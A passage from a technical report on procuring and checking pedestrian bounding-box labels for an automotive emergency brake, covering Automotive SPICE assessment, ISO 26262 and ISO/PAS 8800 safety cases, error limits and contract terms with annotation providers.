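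- Nobody can tell from the image, so the label should carry the mark "unclear".

A supplier has no reason to dispute the boxes that passed, so reviewing its objections alone can only lower the error count. The third person should therefore also look at some boxes that the checker accepted.

### What checking costs

Penquitt and colleagues timed their annotators for the 2026 study. On KITTI, one person took 3.5 seconds on average to search an image for one class and mark the objects, and 7.3 seconds to draw or correct a box. Eleven answers about an object's class took 18.5 seconds altogether. Three people searched each image and two worked on each box. The table applies these times to the invented purchase, with two pedestrians per frame.

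| Check | Annotators' time | Pay at €4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven opinions on each of 300 pedestrian boxes | 1.5 hours | €7 |
| Search for and label all pedestrians in 1,000 frames | 21 hours | €96 |
| The same for the 10,000 test frames | 213 hours | €960 |
| The same for all 100,000 frames | 2,130 hours | €9,600 |

The hourly rate is what the researchers paid a crowdsourcing provider in India. It does not include pay for the experts who wrote the rules, removed duplicate boxes and reviewed the results. A customer with confidential recordings may have to use its own staff, and at €60 an hour the 1,000 frames would cost about €1,300. Searching could also take longer than the table shows, because the average of 3.5 seconds includes images with nothing to mark.

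The more elaborate procedure in the 2025 study would take 127 hours instead of 21 for the 1,000 frames. It combined two ways of drawing boxes and collected an average of 48 answers per object. Extra answers are most useful for doubtful cases, so the customer can start with a few answers per object and ask for more only when people disagree.

Kang and colleagues found it too expensive to audit everything, even in a research institute with its own expert auditors. Their program needs less than five seconds for a 15-second scene, so almost all the cost is paying people to examine its suggestions. The Tier-1 would need 213 hours for the test frames, far less than the more than 8,300 hours it would take to draw all 3 million boxes by hand. This would give it a second, independent set of pedestrian labels for the frames used to decide whether the brake passes its test.

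## What does an Automotive SPICE assessment ask about labelling?

The Tier-1 can check samples to estimate how many labels in one delivery are wrong, but not whether the next delivery will be better. That depends on how the provider works, and an Automotive SPICE assessment is a standard way of judging this in the vehicle industry. Assessors interview a company's staff, look at what they have produced and rate each development process. Vehicle makers use the ratings to evaluate suppliers, and suppliers can have their own subcontractors assessed the same way.

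The quality management centre of the German automotive association (VDA) publishes the assessment model. *Automotive SPICE 4.1* (Harman, 2026) lists the 18 core members of the working group that writes the model, which include BMW, Bosch and NVIDIA but no annotation providers.

VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Reference Model Process Assessment Model Version 4.0* (2023) was the first version to cover machine learning. Lami and Falcini (2026), in *Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements*, call its machine learning content "a first baseline". In April 2026, VDA QMC released a preview of the next version, *Automotive SPICE® Process Reference Model Process Assessment Model Version 4.1 (Preview)* (2026). Harman describes 4.1 as a minor update that removes one practice on the computing resources a machine learning model needs, tidies up the annexes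 and adds or adapts several notes. VDA has now published 4.1, according to its shop page for the final assessors' guidelines, *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026).

Those guidelines explain how to apply the model. The draft, VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Guidelines* (2026), dates from March and drew about 300 comments. The final edition came out in July, so a company preparing for an assessment should check the wording there.

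### Capability levels

Assessors give each process a capability level from 0 to 5. Most assessments in the industry go no higher than level 3.

| Level | Meaning | What it might look like in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0, incomplete | The process is missing or fails to achieve its purpose | Annotators work from chat messages, and nobody checks the result |
| 1, performed | The process achieves its purpose | Annotators label to agreed requirements, and reviewers check the labels |
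| 2, managed | People also plan and monitor the work and control its results | The provider plans reviewers for each batch and keeps instructions under version control |
| 3, established | The process follows a defined standard | Every project starts from the company's standard labelling process |

To reach level 1, a process must at least "largely" achieve its purpose, which the model defines as more than 50 per cent. Level 2 requires more than 85 per cent, and both the planning and the control of results must be largely in place. A process can therefore reach level 1 with considerable gaps. The percentages express the assessors' judgement of the process and don't measure the share of correct labels.

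The model describes what a process should achieve and leaves the method to the company. A provider can store its instructions in a specialised tool or a shared folder, as long as the people who need them can find the right version.

### The six practices for machine learning data

Four processes deal with model development. MLE.1 covers requirements for the model and its data, MLE.2 the model's architecture, MLE.3 its training and MLE.4 its testing. Labelling belongs to a supporting process, SUP.11 (machine learning data management), which has six practices. Its purpose and outcomes have hardly changed since version 4.0, whose wording appears in Eclipse S-CORE's *SUP.11 Machine Learning Data Management*.

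| Practice | What it requires | Possible evidence in the invented purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management system | A system that supports the data work, gives data a status and connects the parties involved | A database that shows whether each batch is "labelled", "checked" or "sent back" |
| 2. Quality approach | Quality criteria, a way of checking them and steps to avoid bias | A definition of a wrong box, sample sizes, and a separate sample of wheelchair users |
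| 3. Collection | Recordings that meet the data requirements, from sources that somebody monitors for changes | A plan for night drives, which the Tier-1 revises when the brake goes on sale in another country |
| 4. Processing | Annotation, analysis and structuring according to the data requirements | Labels that match the version of the instructions recorded for their batch |
| 5. Quality assurance | The checks planned under practice 2 | Results for the 300 sampled boxes, and a record of what happened to rejected batches |
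| 6. Communication | Agreed data that reach everyone affected | A message telling test engineers that batches 1 to 40 follow the old scooter rule |

The practices mention annotation only once, under processing, but the notes beneath them list "reliability and consistency of labelling" as an example of a quality criterion, alongside relevant data sources and completeness. For quality assurance, the notes suggest sample-based reviews or statistical methods, so the acceptance sampling plan from the invented purchase would fit well.

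The notes also list sampling bias, for instance by age or gender, and feedback loop bias as problems to avoid. Feedback loop bias could arise if the Tier-1's own models supply the pre-labels.

A note in SUP.11 refers readers to MLE.3 and MLE.4 for how to create training and test sets. An assessment of SUP.11 alone may therefore not reveal whether frames from the same drive are in both sets.

VDA's draft guidelines mention outsourced labelling in an example about object detection in video, where a project may need a way to have outside workers label the recordings. Assessors should understand how data enter the management system and how people categorise them there. In the invented purchase, they could ask to see how a box drawn by the subcontractor reaches the Tier-1's database and whether the team's name and instruction version are stored with it. The draft also requires a project to define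 its quality criteria before it uses the data, so the Tier-1 could not train the model first and then choose a limit that the labels happen to meet.

The draft has only one formal rating rule for SUP.11, compared with 21 for project management. The rule lowers the rating for practice 1 if the management system does not support a data activity that the project needs. Assessors rely more on their own judgement for the other five practices, so two assessors could reasonably reach different ratings.

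Customers who want a more detailed assessment can use DM SPICE, a separate model for data management. According to intacs' *DM SPICE EU Acts* (2026), SUP.11 overlaps with DM SPICE but is "significantly shorter and less detailed", and assessors who apply DM SPICE can leave SUP.11 out.

A new chapter in the draft guidelines covers AI tools in development. It suggests that assessors consider whether a company approves its AI tools and controls their versions and settings, since the tools' behaviour changes over time. The chapter's example is a developer who reviews and corrects source code written by an AI tool, but the same reasoning applies to a model that produces pre-labels. If the provider lowers that model's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halfway through the project, the provider's records should show the batch in which this happened.

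### Monitoring the annotation provider

A second process, ACQ.4, covers how a customer monitors its suppliers. The draft guidelines apply it to all contract-based suppliers that matter to the project, possibly including engineering services. They do not name annotation providers, but a company that labels recordings to a customer's instructions seems to fit. The Tier-1 would have to show five things:

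1. **Agreement.** The Tier-1 and the provider agree on what information they will exchange, who is responsible for what and how often they will meet. They could agree on a monthly list of all subcontractors and their batches, the log of annotators' questions and the raw results of every quality check.
2. **Exchange.** The provider actually sends this information, and the Tier-1 sends its rulings on new cases back.
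3. **Joint review of the work.** Both sides look at some of the same frames, including disputed boxes, and discuss technical questions, problems and risks.
4. **Review of progress.** They compare schedule, quality and cost with what they agreed. At batch 50 they might notice that the subcontractor is two weeks late and that its annotators now spend 35 seconds on a frame instead of 60.
5. **Correction.** They act on the deviation. If the Tier-1 extends the deadline so that the annotators can slow down again, it records the new date in the agreement.

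Under the draft guidelines, assessors who mark down the first practice because the agreement omits some of the information to be exchanged must also mark down the second. For example, a Tier-1 that never asked for the names of subcontractors cannot defend its second rating by showing that the provider sent everything it had promised.

Under the draft, companies should also check externally developed products and software against pass or fail criteria. A limit of three wrong boxes in 300 is one such criterion. It is unclear how far this part of the draft applies to labels, because its table of processes for externally developed work includes system, software and hardware engineering and supplier monitoring but omits SUP.11 and the four machine learning processes.

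### Whose process gets the rating?

If the vehicle maker has the Tier-1 assessed, the ratings for SUP.11 and ACQ.4 apply to the Tier-1. The assessors may find that it monitors its provider well, but they do not rate the provider, and they may never speak to the subcontractor's annotators.

The assessment might not cover labelling at all. The draft guidelines recommend a set of base processes plus at least one engineering package, and SUP.11 belongs to the machine learning package. If the software package is the only engineering package assessed, a company can get good ratings without anyone examining its data management. The assessment can also leave out supplier monitoring (ACQ.4). In the draft's example of a scope change during an assessment, ACQ.4 is one of two processes missing from the final report. The sponsor, who commissions the assessment, has to approve such an exclusion. Missing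 evidence is not a valid reason to exclude a process, and the draft recommends rating the process "not achieved" instead.

The Tier-1 could also have the annotation provider assessed. A provider that only labels data does not design or train the customer's model, so the scope would have to differ from the recommended one, with a documented reason. It might include SUP.11 for the labelling and ACQ.4 for how the provider monitors its subcontractor. The supporting processes for version control (SUP.8) and changes (SUP.10) would also be useful.

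The scooter rule shows why. Under SUP.10, somebody has to record who asked for the change and why, work out which existing results it affects, approve it before anyone applies it, and confirm that it is in place. For version 1.4 of the instructions, the analysis would have to mention the 80,000 pedestrian boxes in the first 40 batches. The subcontractor's teams, as well as the provider's, would have to confirm that the change was in place.

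Assessors may also rate the same process separately for different sites or organisations. For example, the provider's teams might manage labelling data at level 2 while the subcontractor's teams reach only level 1. The assessors combine these ratings into one, which can hide the weaker team, much as an average miss rate can. But they have to document each rating in the report, so the Tier-1 should ask for the report instead of accepting only the combined rating.

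A rating applies only to the sites, projects and releases the assessment covered. A provider's level 2 rating on a lidar project in one country is weak evidence about a camera project that different people carry out in another country.

### The association's volume on AI in quality management

VDA's draft volume *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026) covers AI as a tool for quality work, such as software that inspects parts with a camera, and expressly excludes vehicle functions with an AI component. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian detector, although it might cover a program that the provider uses to find suspicious labels.

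The draft's advice on ground truth would also suit driving data. It lists incorrect or inconsistent labelling as a typical problem and recommends labelling by experts, validation by independent quality teams and records of where the ground truth came from.

It contains less guidance on companies that supply data. It lists third-party datasets among possible security weaknesses in the supply chain. For AI systems in the highest of its three risk classes, it suggests data sheets that name the data collector and the collection method. It also advises companies to define their contracts with suppliers and service providers when planning how an AI system will operate. A Tier-1 could use these ideas, but they are not a method for assessing an annotation provider. According to VDA QMC's *Project groups status* (2026), the association expected to publish the final volume in the fourth quarter of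 2026.

### Good ratings and bad labels

Automotive SPICE sets no limit on the share of wrong labels, so one project may accept 0.5 per cent and another 5 per cent. Assessors can still question a limit that looks unsuitable.

The notes on labelling are not binding either. VDA QMC warns in its preview against treating the indicators as a mandatory checklist, and the draft guidelines describe the notes as guidance. A provider could fulfil the practice on quality criteria without ever measuring whether its annotators agree, if it uses other suitable criteria.

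A well-run process can also consistently produce the wrong labels. If the data requirements left out wheelchair users, the provider could follow them exactly and earn a high rating for SUP.11. Those requirements belong to MLE.1, which assessors will not rate if the scope includes only SUP.11.

Supporters of process assessment can reply that it finds causes of labelling errors that samples miss. A random sample will probably include none of the 50 people lying on the road, but an assessor who asks a team leader to open the current instructions may notice that the team still uses an old version without the rule for labelling them.

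Assessors can also find out why errors keep coming back. SUP.9, the problem resolution process, requires a company to look for causes, including causes that several problems share. Suppose three of the five wrong boxes in a sample came from annotators who had started work before passing the qualification test. A provider that only corrects the five boxes will probably make the same mistakes in the next delivery. Assessors could find the cause in the problem records and training dates, but not in the corrected boxes.

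This reply is convincing when the cause shows up in records or interviews. It is weaker when everyone shares a misunderstanding, because the annotators, their reviewers and the quality manager would all confidently give the assessor the same wrong answer. The rating rules are based on assessors' experience, which for machine learning goes back only to version 4.0. Neither SUP.11 nor its draft guidance cites data on whether higher-rated suppliers deliver fewer wrong labels.

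The Tier-1 can still use the findings to decide which batches to check. If the assessors report that the subcontractor trains new annotators for only half a day, the Tier-1 should draw a separate sample of 300 boxes from the subcontractor's batches and search some of the frames in them for people without a box.

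## Where do labelling records enter the safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the emergency brake in the invented purchase, the main claim might be that the brake stops for pedestrians in time. That claim depends on a second one, that the detector finds enough pedestrians. A test supports the second claim, and the test depends on labels, so the Tier-1 needs its labelling records to defend the test. It also needs them to show that the training data suited the task.

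Three documents for road vehicles shape this argument. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has failed. A brake that fails to respond to wheelchair users because its training labels left them out belongs mainly under ISO 21448, since the software does what it was trained to do. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

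### The development interface agreement

When one company develops part of a safety-related system for another, ISO 26262 requires the two to make a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side and sets out how the companies will adapt the standard's activities to the project, who will carry out each activity, what information and documents they will exchange, and which tools and supporting processes they will use. Before making the agreement, the customer must judge whether the supplier can do the work.

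The agreement also has to cover assessment. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver can control it. For C and D, someone independent of the development team has to assess whether the system achieves functional safety. For D, the assessor must not depend on the responsible department for management, resources or the decision to release the product. The customer can assess the supplier's share of the work, appoint an outside assessor or accept a sufficiently independent one from the supplier. The vehicle maker has no automatic right to assess the annotation provider, so the Tier-1 has to obtain that access for the vehicle maker.

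For labelled data, the agreement in the invented purchase could divide the work as follows.

| Subject | Tier-1 | Annotation provider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety manager | Knows the hazards of the brake | Knows what the labels are for and can stop a delivery |
| Requirements | Derives them from the brake's safety requirements | Reports rules that annotators cannot apply |
| Labelling | Approves each version of the instructions | Records team, version and pre-label model for every batch |
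| Checks | Draws its own samples and searches for missing pedestrians | Hands over the raw results of its checks |
| Faults | Decides whether they affect the brake or its test | Reports errors that may recur in other batches, even after delivery |
| Assessment | Chooses the assessor with the vehicle maker | Gives access to records and staff, including the subcontractor's |

Some of this overlaps with supplier monitoring under ACQ.4 of Automotive SPICE. A development interface agreement also covers the link to the brake's hazards and the independent assessment.

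It is debatable whether an annotation provider falls under this part of ISO 26262. The standard deals with companies that develop hardware and software for a vehicle. A provider delivers files that never enter the vehicle, and it may do no more than follow the customer's instructions. On the view that this excludes providers, an ordinary quality agreement is enough.

Labels shape a trained detector's behaviour much as source code shapes that of older software. If the provider rewrites the instructions, chooses the pre-label model or rules on doubtful cases, its decisions can affect braking. In that case, a development interface agreement makes sense even if an assessor would not insist on one. A simpler agreement could suffice if the Tier-1 makes all these decisions and checks every delivery itself, though the Tier-1 would still need the same records.

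### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks about datasets

ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 but publishes its introduction and table of contents free. In the chapter on data, the analysis of dataset faults takes up about six pages and dataset verification about one. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the chapter's binding requirements. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and a member of the British committee that follows ISO's work in this field.

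According to this restatement, a company must define a lifecycle for its datasets, from data collection to maintenance, and be able to repeat it if the safety requirements change or a gap emerges once vehicles are on the road. It must also identify which properties of the data matter for safety and analyse how a dataset could fall short, why, and whether that could violate a safety requirement for the AI system. The dataset requirements must prevent or mitigate these shortcomings, and each dataset requirement must be traceable to the AI safety requirements.

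*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources for the AI safety requirements, including the definition of the inputs the system has to handle, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For example, if a brake in use fails to react to people on scooters, the Tier-1 may have to change its labelling rules.

None of the binding requirements that Hawkins lists sets a maximum error rate for labels. Hawkins also gives examples that are not from the standard, as do Abbaspour and colleagues, and a supplier could mistake these for the standard's requirements. The table separates the examples from the requirements.

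| Topic | ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins restates it | Hawkins's example for traffic signs | Abbaspour and colleagues' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset requirements | Must be traceable to AI safety requirements | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | At least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation |
| Dataset faults | Analyse faults, their causes and their effects | – | Use four established methods of safety analysis |
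| Verification | Include it in the lifecycle and keep evidence | Train the labellers and check random samples | Test just above and just below the required number of images |

Abbaspour and colleagues propose a test that checks whether every image in a dataset has annotations, so it can detect an incomplete delivery but not a wrong label. A dataset of 10,000 images fails if one image has no annotations, but passes if all 10,000 have annotations and none of the wheelchair users in them has a box.

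Hawkins's example sets numerical requirements for the detector but not for the label checks. It starts with the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses this to derive a requirement that the detector find stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, and then sets a minimum average precision of 0.90. The company in the example trains its staff to label partly hidden signs and checks random samples, but Hawkins gives neither a sample size nor a number of errors that would fail the dataset. The example is short, so Hawkins may well expect more of a real project.

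In Hawkins, people outside the development team also create the data for the final test. In the invented purchase, the engineers who train the detector would therefore not choose the 10,000 test frames or rule on their labels.

### Analysing how a dataset could fail

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining several methods of analysis, including HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process. For the pedestrian labels, the result might look like this.

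| Guide word | What could go wrong | Possible cause | Effect on the brake | New dataset requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wheelchair users have no box | Annotators take "pedestrian" to mean someone on foot | It ignores wheelchair users | Include them in the definition and check them separately |
| Less | Boxes end above the feet | The pre-label model learned from boxes around visible parts only | It overestimates the distance and brakes late | Set a limit for errors at the bottom edge |
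| Wrong | People pushing bicycles have the class "cyclist" | The instructions have no rule for them | It expects them to move faster | Add a rule with pictures |

Fault tree analysis works in the other direction, starting with an event such as "the brake does not react to a wheelchair user" and tracing it back to possible causes, including missing labels. Somebody has to think of the event first, so guide words are more useful at the start. Both methods depend on the engineers who apply them, who may never write the first row of the table if they also take "pedestrian" to mean someone on foot.

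### A general standard for organising labelling

ISO/IEC 5259-4, also published in 2024, comes from the international committee for AI standards rather than the one for road vehicles. According to ISO's public summary, it is a framework of common organisational approaches to data quality for organisations of any type or size. It includes guidance on organising the labelling of training data for supervised learning, but does not define particular services, platforms or tools. ISO/IEC 5259-3, in the same series, contains requirements and guidelines for managing data quality. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists it under information technology and AI.

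An annotation provider could apply ISO/IEC 5259-4 to product photographs for an online shop as well as to recordings for a brake, whereas a vehicle safety standard requires the developer to start from what could happen on the road. The Tier-1 could therefore cite the provider's use of ISO/IEC 5259-4 as evidence of orderly work, much like a good rating for SUP.11, but it would still have to show that the labels are good enough for this brake.

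### When a labelling tool needs evidence of its own

For each software tool used in development, ISO 26262 requires the company to consider whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one go undetected. If so, the company estimates how likely a later step is to prevent or detect the error. These answers determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3.

At level 1, the company does not have to qualify the tool. At levels 2 and 3, it needs evidence such as experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the tool's maker developed it, or tests of the tool. The choice of evidence also depends on the hazard's grade. The table shows how the Tier-1 might judge four labelling tools.

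| Tool | Possible fault | Chance that a later step finds it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that plots the project's costs | A wrong total | Irrelevant, because it cannot affect the labels | None |
| Annotation tool | After an update, it saves every box five pixels too far left | High, if someone exports and compares known boxes after each update | Records of that comparison |
| Pre-label model for training data | It misses people in dark clothing | Medium at best, because annotators notice only some missing boxes | Tests on the groups that matter |
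| Model that labels test frames without human checks | It misses the same people as the brake's detector | Low, because the test is the last check | Strong evidence, or labels made by people |

If a supplier argues that its pre-label model needs no evidence because annotators correct the output, it needs to measure how many errors they correct. In the earlier invented example, annotators noticed only 60 per cent of the pedestrians without a pre-label, which would hardly justify high confidence.

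ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on confidence in tools, and its headings separate frameworks for developing AI models from tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. A labelling model seems to belong to the second group. It is harder to test than a file converter because even a good labelling model makes mistakes. The Tier-1 would need error rates for each important group of pedestrians instead of a single pass-or-fail result, and new tests whenever the supplier changes the model or its threshold.

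### Label accuracy in a published safety case

Complete safety cases for commercial driving software are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that works only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The system is meant for rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 documents and other items of evidence.

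The claim that SMIRK's labels are accurate can be traced in four steps:

1. **Hazards.** SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake when there is nobody in front of the car.
2. **Safety requirements.** The model must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. It must also locate pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres.
3. **Label requirements.** Each box must contain the entire pedestrian and be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. All pedestrians must have correct labels. A table in the safety case links these rules to the two requirements in step 2.
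4. **Evidence.** The simulator knows which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script turns them into a box. Borg and colleagues therefore treat label accuracy as implicit, though they also examined a sample by hand.

This is strong evidence for simulated images, but even here a label could follow the rules and still be a poor reference. In one image, the pedestrian was almost entirely outside the frame, and a single pixel below the visible arm had probably made the reference box much larger. The model's box overlapped the reference box by only 30 per cent, so it counted as a false detection.

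The table in the safety case does not link the label requirements to the limit on missed pedestrians, which is 7 per cent within 50 metres. The omission hardly matters in a simulator that records where every pedestrian is. When people make the labels, missing boxes would distort the measured miss rate, so the Tier-1 supplier should add that link.

The requirements in SMIRK's safety case apply only to upright pedestrians, not to people sitting or lying on the road, and all eight simulated figures are on foot. A customer reading the safety case could see that the evidence does not extend to wheelchair users.

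### If the labels were bought

Borg and colleagues think SMIRK's requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, but that data management is one of the two stages that would change most. The table shows where an annotation provider's records would enter such a safety case.

| Part of the safety case | In SMIRK | With bought labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Three rules for label accuracy | Also rules for hidden people, doubtful cases and tolerances |
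| Justification of the requirements | Formal inspection by the project partners | Also a trial with annotators and their questions |
| Record of how the data were made | Scripts that others can run again | Batches, teams, instruction versions, pre-label models and corrections |
| Results of data checks | Code reviews, automatic checks and a sample examined by hand | The customer's own samples and its search for missing pedestrians |
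| Data for the final test | Simulated people who do not appear in the training data | Frames from other drives, labelled independently |

Unlike a script, annotators might not produce the same boxes if they did the work again. The Tier-1 supplier cannot reproduce their labels, so it needs records of how they worked.

Two of SMIRK's label requirements would also need new wording. One sets a tolerance of 10 per cent, which is less than one pixel for a distant pedestrian eight pixels wide, and no annotator can reliably work that precisely. The other requires correct labels for all pedestrians, which cannot be proved from a sample, so the Tier-1 would have to state how many errors it can tolerate and why.

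### What companies do in practice

For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 people, many of them safety engineers or researchers. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations generally had no established way to meet its 49 binding requirements. The thesis suggests that this is partly because no law requires them to and the text is likely to change.

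One participant said people collect evidence by hand from different places and assemble it into a safety case. Another said teams had sometimes left the documentation until the end. Teams cannot leave labelling records that late, because the annotators who know what happened may have gone by then.

Six of the participants judged how far AI could take over the work in five chapters of ISO/PAS 8800. They accepted a high degree of automation for the chapter on data, and one said that data labelling can now be automated very effectively. According to the thesis, a person could also just monitor the work for this chapter and step in when necessary. As with pre-labels, this arrangement is riskier for test data than for training data.

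The thesis provides limited evidence about labels bought from suppliers. The professions it lists don't include annotation or data management, at least half of the participants in each round worked in Sweden, and the researchers relied on what participants told them without observing their work.

Published applications of the standards also do not show how a company would defend to an assessor the pedestrian labels it had bought. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, a task that does not need complex sensors. SMIRK gets its labels from a simulator, and Hawkins's example does not involve an outside provider.

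Companies may also be reluctant to be named in a safety case. SMIRK's industry partners did not want to be named anywhere that might suggest they were liable, so the project removed most traces of who had contributed what. A Tier-1 supplier cannot do this with its labels, because it has to know which company labelled which batch.

### Who decides how good the labels must be?

ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. This is reasonable, because a braking system with radar may tolerate more missed detections by its camera than one without radar, so a single limit on labelling errors would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

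The drawback is that the companies have to agree on a limit themselves, and the customer may prefer a lenient one. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

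Where a target does exist, the Tier-1 can derive a limit for missing labels from it. Let *R* be the required detection rate, *m* the rate measured in the test and *a* the share of pedestrians without a label. In the worst case, the detector misses every unlabelled pedestrian, and its true detection rate is *m*(1 − *a*). It therefore still meets the requirement if

*a* ≤ 1 − *R* / *m*.

In the worst case, if the vehicle maker requires the software to find 95 per cent of pedestrians, the labels may omit at most 2.1 per cent of pedestrians when the test shows 97 per cent, and none when it shows exactly 95 per cent. In its final test, SMIRK found about 98 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres, and the requirement was 93 per cent, so its labels could have omitted about 5 per cent. The published detection rate is 94.4 per cent because the researchers also counted images without a pedestrian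 in the total.

This calculation covers only missing boxes. An overall limit also does not protect small groups. In the invented purchase, wheelchair users make up about 1.25 per cent of pedestrians, so labellers could miss every one of them and still stay below the limit of 2.1 per cent. The Tier-1 therefore needs separate limits for such groups, and it should put the calculation in the safety case so that an assessor can challenge it.

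## What can a contract and the law secure?

The Tier-1's safety case may allow labels to omit at most 2.1 per cent of pedestrians, but the annotation provider has to meet that limit only if it has agreed to do so. The same applies to supplying the logs, raw check results and lists of subcontractors that the Tier-1 wants as evidence. The Tier-1 has to secure most of this by contract, because the law places duties mainly on the companies that sell vehicles and vehicle parts.

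### Partnership or the lowest price?

Vehicle makers traditionally send a fixed specification to several suppliers and choose the cheapest offer. An interviewee who worked on autonomous driving told Heyn and colleagues that this was already hard with ordinary software and is "like impossible here". The researchers explain that engineers learn only during development which conditions a perception system works in, and that they have to keep improving the data and labels even after the cars are on the road. In the invented purchase, nobody noticed until batch 38 that the instructions lacked a rule for electric scooters.

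The interviewee's company had therefore looked for suppliers with whom it could discuss problems and make changes without reopening commercial negotiations, rather than simply choosing the cheapest or most accurate. Other vehicle makers partner with technology companies or buy start-ups, including some that offer annotation. Heyn and colleagues recommend against conventional sourcing for this kind of work.

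Success is also hard to specify in advance. An engineer at a supplier said that customers send abstract requirements, such as never missing a single pedestrian, which the engineer then has to break down into feasible ones. A colleague said that vehicle makers push for better-defined quality metrics but that suppliers find these very hard to devise.

At the researchers' workshop, participants cast 46 votes on problems in working with other companies. Tools received ten votes, transparency nine, collaboration seven, contracts three and negotiations two. Tools are a problem because companies develop their own and may not want to share them. The participants seem to have cared more about seeing each other's work than about contract wording, but a customer often needs a contract to get that access.

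This is weak evidence for partnerships, because both accounts of choosing a supplier come from the same interviewee, and the researchers did not compare labels bought through partnerships with labels bought on firm terms. Firm terms also have advantages. The Tier-1 cannot compare three offers if each provider has priced a different definition of a pedestrian box. Once one provider has labelled 60 of the 100 batches, moving the rest elsewhere means training new annotators, so the provider can charge a high price for every change. If the people who trusted each other leave, or another company buys the provider, the Tier-1 can enforce only what both sides agreed.

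The Tier-1 can combine the two approaches in a contract that leaves some labelling rules open but specifies how the two sides change them and what a change costs.

### Terms for the invented purchase

Suppose the provider charges 10 cents a box, or €300,000 for the 3 million boxes. The table shows terms that the Tier-1 could propose.

| Term | Possible wording | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Paid pilot | "Three providers label the same 1,000 frames at their quoted prices." | The Tier-1 can compare offers and finds gaps in its rules early |
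| Joint revision | "Both sides discuss open questions weekly and approve each new version of the instructions." | Rules can change without a new contract |
| Acceptance rule | "A delivery passes with up to 3 wrong boxes in a random sample of 300." | Both sides know beforehand when a delivery fails |
| Correction | "The provider corrects its own errors within ten working days at no charge." | The Tier-1 does not pay twice for the same label |
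| Notice of change | "The provider gives ten days' notice before it changes a model, threshold, tool, site or checking rate." | The Tier-1 can inspect the first batches made in the new way |
| Subcontractors | "No other company works on the recordings without written approval." | The Tier-1 knows who makes the labels |
| Audit | "The customer or its auditor may inspect records and interview annotators twice a year and after any serious error." | The Tier-1 can compare reports with the actual work |
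| Records | "The provider hands over the records with each batch and keeps a copy until claims have expired." | The evidence survives if the provider closes |
| Same duties below | "The provider puts these duties into its contracts with subcontractors." | The terms reach companies with which the Tier-1 has no contract |

At these prices, a pilot with three providers would cost about €9,000, or 3 per cent of the whole purchase. It would also show which providers ask about difficult cases and which guess. But a provider may assign its best annotators to the pilot, so the Tier-1 should compare the first ordinary batches with the pilot work.

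The Tier-1 can also use the pilot to write the rules. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that tool developers, annotators and product owners meet before they finalise the requirements. A researcher at a Tier-1 warned that teams that skip planning to save time end up redoing the work.

The contract could set aside 5 per cent of the price (€15,000) for later changes and fix an hourly rate for them. Without an agreed rate, the two companies might spend longer negotiating than relabelling. When the scooter rule changes, somebody has to search the first 40,000 frames again. Penquitt and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per image. At that speed, the search would take one person about 40 hours, including the time to draw about 800 boxes, and would cost €800 at €20 an hour.

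The Tier-1 should pay for relabelling when it changes the rules, because the provider followed the rules it had. A provider that has to do this work for free will add the risk to its price. The provider should pay when its annotators broke a clear rule, and it should also look for the same error elsewhere. If the Tier-1 finds 20 wheelchair users whom one team left out, the provider should search all of that team's batches, not just add the 20 missing boxes.

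A provider may bypass subcontractor approval if it takes too long. For example, a provider that needs thirty more annotators by Monday may be tempted not to ask a customer that takes three weeks to reply. To reduce this risk, the Tier-1 could approve two or three subcontractors before the work starts, using the same qualification test for each.

The last term in the table needs the most care because, if the subcontractor refuses an audit, the Tier-1 normally has a claim only against the provider. The Tier-1 can withhold payment for batches without complete records, or ask for a clause that lets it enforce the audit right directly against the subcontractor, where national law allows this.

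### How payment and penalties change the work

Each way of paying rewards some behaviour that the customer does not want.

| The customer pays | What the provider gains from | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Per frame | Leaving out boxes, since each takes time and brings in no money | Pay more for crowded frames and search for missing pedestrians |
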